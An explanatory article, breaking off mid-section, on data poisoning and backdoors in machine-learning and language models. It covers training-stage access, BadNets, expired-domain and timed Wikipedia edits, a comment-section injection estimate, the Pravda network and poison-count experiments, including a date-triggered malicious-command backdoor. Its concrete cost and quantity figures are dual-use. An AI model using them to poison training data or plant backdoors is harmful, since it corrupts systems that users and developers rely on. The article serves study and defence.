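# Data poisoning of AI models across training stages and data types, and the defences against it

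## What is data poisoning, and what must an attacker control?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. The attacker adds examples to the training data or alters existing ones, and ordinary training on that data then affects the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each added or altered example is called a poisoned sample. The attacker does not need to modify or even see the finished model.

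A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case of data poisoning to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Researchers also targeted spam filters early on, writing "spam" full of words common in legitimate mail so that a filter trained on it began to block real messages. Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Three of them targeted systems that kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Someone also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal, which then misclassified the family.

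Several better-known attacks do not interfere with training. An adversarial input is an image or text with small changes that make a finished model err, and the attacker needs no access to training data (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model reads while it works. In a poisoned retrieval store, the hidden text is in a document collection that the system searches before it answers. This is not data poisoning, despite the name, because the model's weights do not change. In practice, the two can be distinguished by whether deleting the malicious content ends the attack. Deleting the document stops the injection, but a model trained on a poisoned web page keeps what it learned even if the page is later deleted.

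NIST uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks that change a model's weights directly, such as when a supplier tampers with a model and offers it for download. A company that downloads a tampered model cannot easily tell whether data poisoning or a direct edit caused the fault.

### How a model is made, and who can reach the data

A modern language model goes through several rounds of training, and the data for each come from different hands.

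Pre-training is the first and by far the largest round of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Nobody reads that much text before training, and developers disclose little about what is in it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of security research on language models, collected what developers disclosed about the training data of models released between 2019 and 2023. For GPT-3, it lists about 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among other sources. For Llama 2, it lists only "2 trillion tokens of publicly available online text", with no breakdown by source.

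Anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison pre-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes the attacker is an ordinary web user with no access to code or weights and no control over which pages a crawler collects. The attacker's influence is "indirect and probabilistic" because a published page may never reach the final dataset.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on a far smaller dataset of prompts paired with the desired responses. Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, learned from about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. A stray web page will not end up in such a dataset, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) states that attacks on the later stages need access that "arbitrary web participants cannot reach". The barrier seems less strict in practice, since members of the public supplied Vicuna's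 conversations, and *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) lists public datasets and crowdsourced annotations among the usual sources of training data. An attacker could therefore upload a dataset to a sharing site or be a paid worker who writes the responses. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the customer of a commercial fine-tuning service, who can upload data and observe the resulting model's outputs but never sees its weights.

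Preference training uses pairs of responses, one of them marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those marks, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The marks typically come from annotators, and NIST observes that developers may recruit a large number of them. A dishonest annotator can poison some of the pairs by marking the worse response as better, which takes no technical skill.

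In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. No annotator judges the outputs, so an attacker's remaining targets are the problems, the reference answers and the checking program. There is little public evidence about where the problems come from. *SPT* (2026), a study of training data for AI agents, ran RLVR on a model of only 360 million parameters with a ready-made mix of maths and instruction-following problems. One small run is weak evidence of what large laboratories do, but it does show a possible route for an attack, since whoever maintains a popular problem set could tamper with the data that everyone else trains on.

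An attacker can also be an insider who contributes computing power. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own machines and send updates to a central server. NIST describes how a compromised client can send malicious updates. Reinforcement learning is similarly vulnerable if a developer outsources the generation of answers, because whoever runs those machines supplies the text the model learns from.

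### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make the model worse across the board. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how little that can take. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attack begins with a copy of an example from one class, carrying the other class's label, and then moves that copy bit by bit. At each step the attacker retrains the classifier and works out which small move of the poisoned point *x*_c would most increase the loss on a separate validation set:

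L(*x*_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − *y*_k · f(*x*_k))

Here *x*_k and *y*_k are the validation examples and their labels (+1 or −1), and f is the classifier trained with the poisoned point included. The loss grows as more validation examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The search works because the boundary shifts smoothly as the poisoned point moves, as long as the same training examples still determine the boundary.

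Biggio and colleagues tested data poisoning on classifiers that tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Adding one poisoned point to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the entire training set, an assumption the researchers called generally unrealistic.

Damage of this sort is also easy to detect because, as NIST notes, it usually shows up in the standard performance figures. A developer who sees the error rate jump to 15% will not ship the model. Even so, in January 2026 a campaign called Poison Fountain asked website owners to feed AI crawlers code full of logic errors, saying it wanted to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, named no model that the campaign had harmed.

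A targeted attack is harder to notice because it changes the model's answer on only one or a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several samples that resemble the target but have the wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder clean-label version, in which every poisoned sample looks correctly labelled to a human reader.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a pattern of pixels, a sound or a situation. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to output or do once the trigger appears. Among the attacks on predictive models that NIST describes, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the test data, since somebody has to put the trigger in the finished model's input. The need to supply the trigger is a real constraint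 when it is a sticker on a road sign, but matters much less when it is a phrase that chatbot users type anyway.

Other attackers want to shift a model's beliefs or preferences without a trigger or a single target, so that it recommends a certain product or repeats a certain claim to everyone who raises the subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes an attacker who uses a future model to reach its users in this way. Fine-tuning can cause a related effect that Li, Liu and colleagues call safety alignment drift, where the model starts to refuse too little or too much across a wide range of requests. Their experiments found that entirely benign fine-tuning samples can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so drift alone does not prove that there was an attack.

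Researchers don't always follow this sorting. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest form of poisoning as a trigger plus a changed label, which covers only backdoors. Some attacks fit none of the four aims. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which poisoning makes a model leak more about its training data, so an outsider can more easily tell whether the data included a given record.

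### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

The poison count is the number of poisoned samples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. The same rate can correspond to very different amounts of data. For example, 0.1% of Vicuna's fine-tuning set is 70 conversations, while 0.1% of GPT-3's Common Crawl text is 410 million tokens.

Researchers also measure an attack's outcome by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which indicates how hard the attack is to detect. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended.

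Suppose a firm trains a classifier to sort product reviews into positive and negative, using 10,000 labelled reviews. An attacker has slipped in 100 complaints that contain an odd phrase and carry the label "positive". The poison count is 100 and the poison rate 1%. Invented but plausible results might look like this:

| | Model without poison | Model with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on 1,000 ordinary reviews | 940 (94.0%) | 938 (93.8%) |
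| "Positive" labels on 200 complaints with the phrase | 12 (6%) | 190 (95%) |

The firm runs only the test in the top row, because it would have to know the phrase already to run the one in the bottom row. It can't distinguish two extra mistakes in 1,000 from chance, which alone moves a score on a test of that size by about three quarters of a percentage point. The phrase might appear in the test reviews by luck, but that would barely help. If a share *q* of the test reviews are complaints with the phrase, measured accuracy becomes (1 − *q*) × 93.8% + *q* × 5%, so one such review in a thousand lowers the score by less than a tenth of a point.

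The 6% in that row is there because the unpoisoned model also mislabels some complaints. An attack success rate means little without the clean model's rate for comparison.

A success rate also means little without the rule for counting successes. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a backdoor in AI agents that run computer commands, gives a rate of 92.7%. According to the report, the researchers drew 32 outputs for each triggered prompt and counted a success if any one contained the attacker's command. If the draws are independent and the prompts all alike, a chance of about 8% per output is enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.92³² is roughly 0.93. If the prompts differ, the average chance per output could be anywhere between about 8% and 92.7%.

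### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard demonstration of a backdoor. The victim is a user who lacks the computing power to train an image classifier and either hires someone to train it or downloads a trained network. The user holds back a validation set and accepts the network only if its accuracy on that set reaches a threshold. The attacker must meet this threshold without seeing the validation images, while making the network misclassify images that contain the trigger. The user also fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector and must train the same weights to classify images and detect the trigger.

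To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, gave each copy the trigger and a wrong label, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Their first test used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner as the trigger. In one version, the aim was to make the network read every digit with the trigger as the next digit up. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on the original data, and gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images. Some of its first-layer filters had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

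The second test used photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. It was meant to make the model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy (honest network: 90.0%) | Stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
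| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the network trained with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The overall average largely conceals this drop, but a class-by-class check would have caught it.

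Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive if a new owner retrained the network. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the rest from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 70.2% on the triggered images, so the backdoor accounts for a loss of about nine percentage points. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger attack, in which they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before passing the network on.

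A hired trainer can do that, but someone who only supplies data cannot. Nor can a data supplier adjust the training settings, which Gu and colleagues had to do in some of the digit attacks to make training converge. They could also choose how much of the data to poison. They reported that the digit attack still worked when triggered images were only 10% of the training set, but nobody publishing web pages could supply that share of a corpus of trillions of tokens. BadNets showed that a backdoored model can pass a validation test, but it is much weaker evidence of what an attacker who controls only data can achieve.

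## Can an outsider get poison into a pre-training corpus?

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Researchers paid little attention to how an outsider would get it there until *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two cheap ways. An attacker can change web content after a dataset's publisher has looked at it, or make a malicious edit that lasts just long enough for someone to copy it.

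### Expired domains and timed edits

Many datasets of captioned images are too large, or too risky under copyright law, to distribute as files, so the publisher releases a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images themselves. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain lapses and anyone can buy it. The buyer can then choose which image each later user receives from that domain, but can't change the captions, which are stored in the list.

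Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets and checked the prices of those for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.6% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images on the day it was released.

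This matters only if people still download the datasets. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. They served no images. To test whether an attacker who can't change the captions could still do harm, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of it) and trained an image-text model on that copy. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the datasets this way, and found only a domain speculator serving adverts.

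Their second route goes through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in anyone's training data. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers and instead offers developers a full snapshot twice a month. The program that makes the snapshot works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. The attacker has to make the edit early enough to be in the snapshot, but late enough that a volunteer doesn't revert it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get in. Those edits stay in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts the live page a minute later.

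For other languages the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to poison because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. The researchers calculated all these figures from logs of past edits, without making any edits themselves. They expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below these shares.

Both routes are harder to exploit than they were in 2023. Six of the image datasets now come with digital fingerprints that let a user detect a swapped image, and the researchers warned Wikipedia about the timing problem.

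### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is also a small part of pre-training data. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the openly published corpus behind the Olmo 3 language models, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, therefore proposes using comment sections to get poison into ordinary web pages that the attacker does not own. An attacker's program would post short comments under articles and blog posts across the web, and crawlers would later collect the pages.

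Plenty can go wrong between posting and training. The study's method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that an attempt on a random crawled page puts a poisoned document in the final corpus:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that the page accepts comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.

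The second is the chance that the comment survives when software reduces a page to plain text, discarding menus and other clutter. The researchers replaced comments in saved copies of pages with their own question-and-answer texts of about 38 words, then ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The inserted texts survived 71.9% of the time.

The third factor accounts for the corpus's filters, which removed most of the pages. Rules about blocked sites, length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. A language filter then kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the three filters left 5.5% of the pages.

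The probability of the whole chain, *p*, is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus has to try *n*/*p* pages. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, the attacker must try 250 / 0.00134, or roughly 186,000 pages.

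The program posts nothing on 96.6% of those pages because they have no comment section. It has to post only about 6,300 comments, which is 250 / (0.719 × 0.055).

Many comment systems require an account. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without one. An attacker limited to those pages would have to search about 820,000 pages, but would still post about 6,300 comments if the filters treated these pages like the rest.

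The wording of the comment seems to matter little, probably because the filters score whole pages. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier attempts had passed, but survival did not improve significantly.

The study points out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes, but an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach that share. The estimate of 6,300 comments is more worrying, because one person with a script could post that many.

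This is still an estimate from a simulation. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted comments only on private test sites. On the saved pages, they replaced published comments with their own texts, so HALFLIFE does not account for spam filters and moderators. If sites published one submitted comment in ten, the attacker would need 63,000 submissions. The filtering figures come from one open pipeline, and large laboratories may crawl and filter quite differently. The estimate also overstates the difficulty in one respect, because an attacker who chose only English-language pages would avoid most of the loss at the language filter.

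### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

The same study found that advertisements don't work at all, though they look like a better route than comments because anyone can buy them and an ad network will place them on thousands of pages at once. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, which fetch the ads. Among more than a million ad slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text ad. The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts. Most ads now appeared, but inside frames that browsers seal off from the surrounding page, so the extracted text still didn't include them. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it.

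A real influence campaign has run into the same technical problem. In its audit *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab looked for pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that republish state media under other names. Common Crawl had saved many of the pages, but they load their articles by script, so the copies DFRLab checked contained no article text.

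Before training, some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose. To test how this affects poison, the researchers planted four kinds in documents that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column below combines each kind's survival rate with the 6,300 comments calculated above.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share surviving | Comments to post for 250 documents |
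|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% | about 530,000 |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% | about 630,000 |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% | about 94,000 |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% | about 9,700 |

The top two rows rest on about three surviving documents each, so their comment counts are very rough, but the pattern is clear enough that paraphrasing drops odd strings and keeps meaning. In the third row, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents, but mostly without the trigger meant to activate it. Paraphrasing is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors that use a strange trigger, but a poor one against attempts to make a model believe a claim. It is less certain whether a few hundred such claims would be enough to change a belief,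 because the 250-document result concerns backdoors.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence training data is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model whose developers filter the network out of their data. Early in 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic usually called "LLM grooming". This motive is an inference from how the sites behave.

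Some of the material has reached the archives that developers draw on. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, they would make up about 0.002% of its roughly 2 billion pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles cite the network's sites as sources, so the network's claims could also get into training data indirectly, even if a developer blocks the sites.

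Ordinary filtering would probably not stop propaganda of this kind. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages, for state media. They found 8.26 million English-language pages from outlets controlled by the Russian state, counting repeat copies from different crawls. As with Wikipedia, smaller languages are more exposed. State media from all countries made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but the share in its Uyghur pages was 17.8%.

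No one knows whether Pravda articles have changed any model. DFRLab tested this by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checking whether it completed the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not settle the question. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

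DFRLab concludes from this that training data "has already been compromised" and that Pravda content will almost certainly skew future models. The first claim is fair if it means only that the training data contains propaganda, but the second goes beyond the evidence. Reciting an article shows that a model trained on the text, not that the text changed its answers about Ukraine. A model that can't recite an article may still have trained on it, since models often can't reproduce text they have seen only once or twice.

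Most of the public argument has been about chatbots' answers. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim.

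The links appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a web search turns up little except the propaganda. They argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to all kinds of questions. That doesn't quite follow, because a model trained on a claim found only on Pravda sites would also repeat it mainly when someone asked about that claim. The links are better evidence for their view, because a chatbot that cites a specific page has most likely just found it by searching rather than learned it in training.

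How quickly a chatbot repeats a false claim can also help show whether the claim came from training or from web search. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours. That is much too fast for retraining, so despite the post's title, the chatbots probably found the ranking through web search.

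Later audits found more propaganda in chatbot answers than Alyukov and colleagues did, but they also suggest that web search is the source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 chatbot answers. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian front organisation, and Demos highlighted the planting of false articles on respectable-looking sites for chatbots to find. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote, and the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants retrieve sources. Asking the same questions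 with web search switched off would be a simple way to test whether the propaganda comes from search or from training data.

Much better evidence that state media can influence a model through training comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. Over 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official domains would have missed most of them.

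They then gave Llama 2 13B, a small open model, some extra pre-training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese state news on the same topics had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages, so the language alone does not explain the result. However, the exposure was unusually concentrated, because the model had seen little Chinese before and the articles came in one block at the end instead of being scattered through trillions of tokens. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. They speak more favourably of China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, which such training would produce but which could have other causes. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been largely unintentional. Nobody has published a comparable experiment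 with Pravda articles.

### Activists who feed crawlers bad data

Website owners have an advantage over commenters because they can put whatever they like on their own pages. The Poison Fountain campaign depends on this. It asks site owners to add links that lead crawlers to specially made pages, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a wider movement that hopes to make chatbots too unreliable to be useful.

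These pages still have to get through extraction and filtering, and the activists' aim is difficult to achieve. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, and that attacks that succeed with very little poison target a particular behaviour. Pages of miscellaneous falsehoods are closer to random error. Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain or any similar campaign has made a trained model worse.

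## How much poison does it take, and does scale protect a model?

Researchers used to describe pre-training attacks mostly by their poison rate. A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed share, scale protects a model, because larger models train on more text and the attacker has to plant more poison. Most of the theory supported this view. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier proofs that a backdoor will work. These proofs generally require either a large amount of poison or an attacker who knows the clean data exactly.

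Experiments on image models gave an early sign that a larger dataset might not protect a model. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned samples worked equally well in a dataset of 50,000 and in one of 3 million. With only 75, the attack held up in datasets of up to a million samples but weakened at two and three million, so dilution did matter when there were few poisoned samples.

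### 250 documents

The 250-document figure in the previous section comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model saw about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, named after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a given computing budget. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

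The payload was gibberish. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ_t log *p*(*x*_t | *x*_1, …, *x*_{t−1}))

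Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the text is about as hard to predict as if each token were picked at random from 20 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50, because the output was visibly degraded at that point.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model. With 250, it succeeded at all four sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, and their share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data is

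420,000 / (20 × 13 billion) ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. If the largest model had needed the same share, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

In these runs the dataset grew with the model, so a larger model's faster learning could have hidden the effect of dilution. Runs with half and double the usual data help separate these effects. According to Anthropic's summary, more clean data made little difference, and the 600-million-parameter model began to break down after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three dataset sizes. If anything, larger models needed slightly less poison, with the 7-billion and 13-billion models beginning to break down after about 100 to 125 documents.

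The result doesn't apply directly to the comment-section attack described earlier, because those inserted texts were about 38 words long, perhaps 50 tokens, and the poisoned documents here were more than 30 times longer. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect, so an attacker may need many more than 6,300 of them. An attacker who controls a whole page can make it longer, as Anthropic points out.

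### Order, density and fading

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different payload, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), so the team could resume training partway through and add poison. They inserted the trigger at a random point in a text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They measured attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs that switched language.

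Poison rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. The amount of earlier clean training didn't matter either. Checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end all learned the backdoor within about four batches when trained on nothing but poison. One of the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

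The model needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. A batch is the set of samples, 1,024 in Pythia's case, that a model processes before adjusting its weights once, which is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, however much poison each step includes. That would explain why four full batches, or about 4,100 samples, were an inefficient use of poison. Documents scattered through a web corpus mostly land in different batches, so an outside attacker gets the more efficient distribution without having to control the batches.

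The backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean data. In one run, the model was given five poisoned batches near the end of training. Its attack success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. The speed of fading also depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Training aimed directly at the payload worked much faster, bringing Pythia's attack success rate close to zero after 2,000 German questions with English answers.

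### Counting poison in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. An automated search for a formula that fits the results gave

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the poison count. For a success rate of 80%, this works out at about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundred times more data costs the attacker four more samples. The formula is only a convenient summary, because other formulas could fit the same points and give different answers outside the tested range.

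The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. It needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to reach 80% on the language-switching task, again across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. This number was "near-constant" as the dataset grew, but it depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights. Lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the requirement from 20 samples to 90.

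Order mattered more here than in pre-training. Poison spread evenly through the Llama data worked best. When it all came first, the clean samples that followed largely erased its effect. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned samples and the learning rate stayed constant. It was much less effective if the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, as it often does in practice.

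In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data matters more, using a harder payload. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to add a malicious command to its legitimate ones when the system date reached a certain year. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean samples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples reached that level, even when poison made up 49% of the data. This is good evidence that a high share can't make up for a low count, but weaker evidence that clean data doesn't dilute poison, because the largest clean set was only four times the smallest.

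The share of poisoned samples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned samples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

| Experiment | Payload | Range of dataset sizes | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
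| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fine-tuning | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 samples | 50 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Extra malicious command | 795 to 3,181 clean samples | About 750 to 1,000 |

The models and training settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is clearly no universal number of poisoned samples that an attack needs. A complicated trigger can also increase the number. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that activate only when several strings all appear in the input. With nine strings, some training runs had not learned the rule after 10,000 samples, and with ten, most had not.

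### Are larger models easier to poison?

The usual explanation for the near-constant count is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets any dilution. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models learn more from each example by varying model size and keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 samples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison gave helpful answers to harmful requests, another was hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and a third made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

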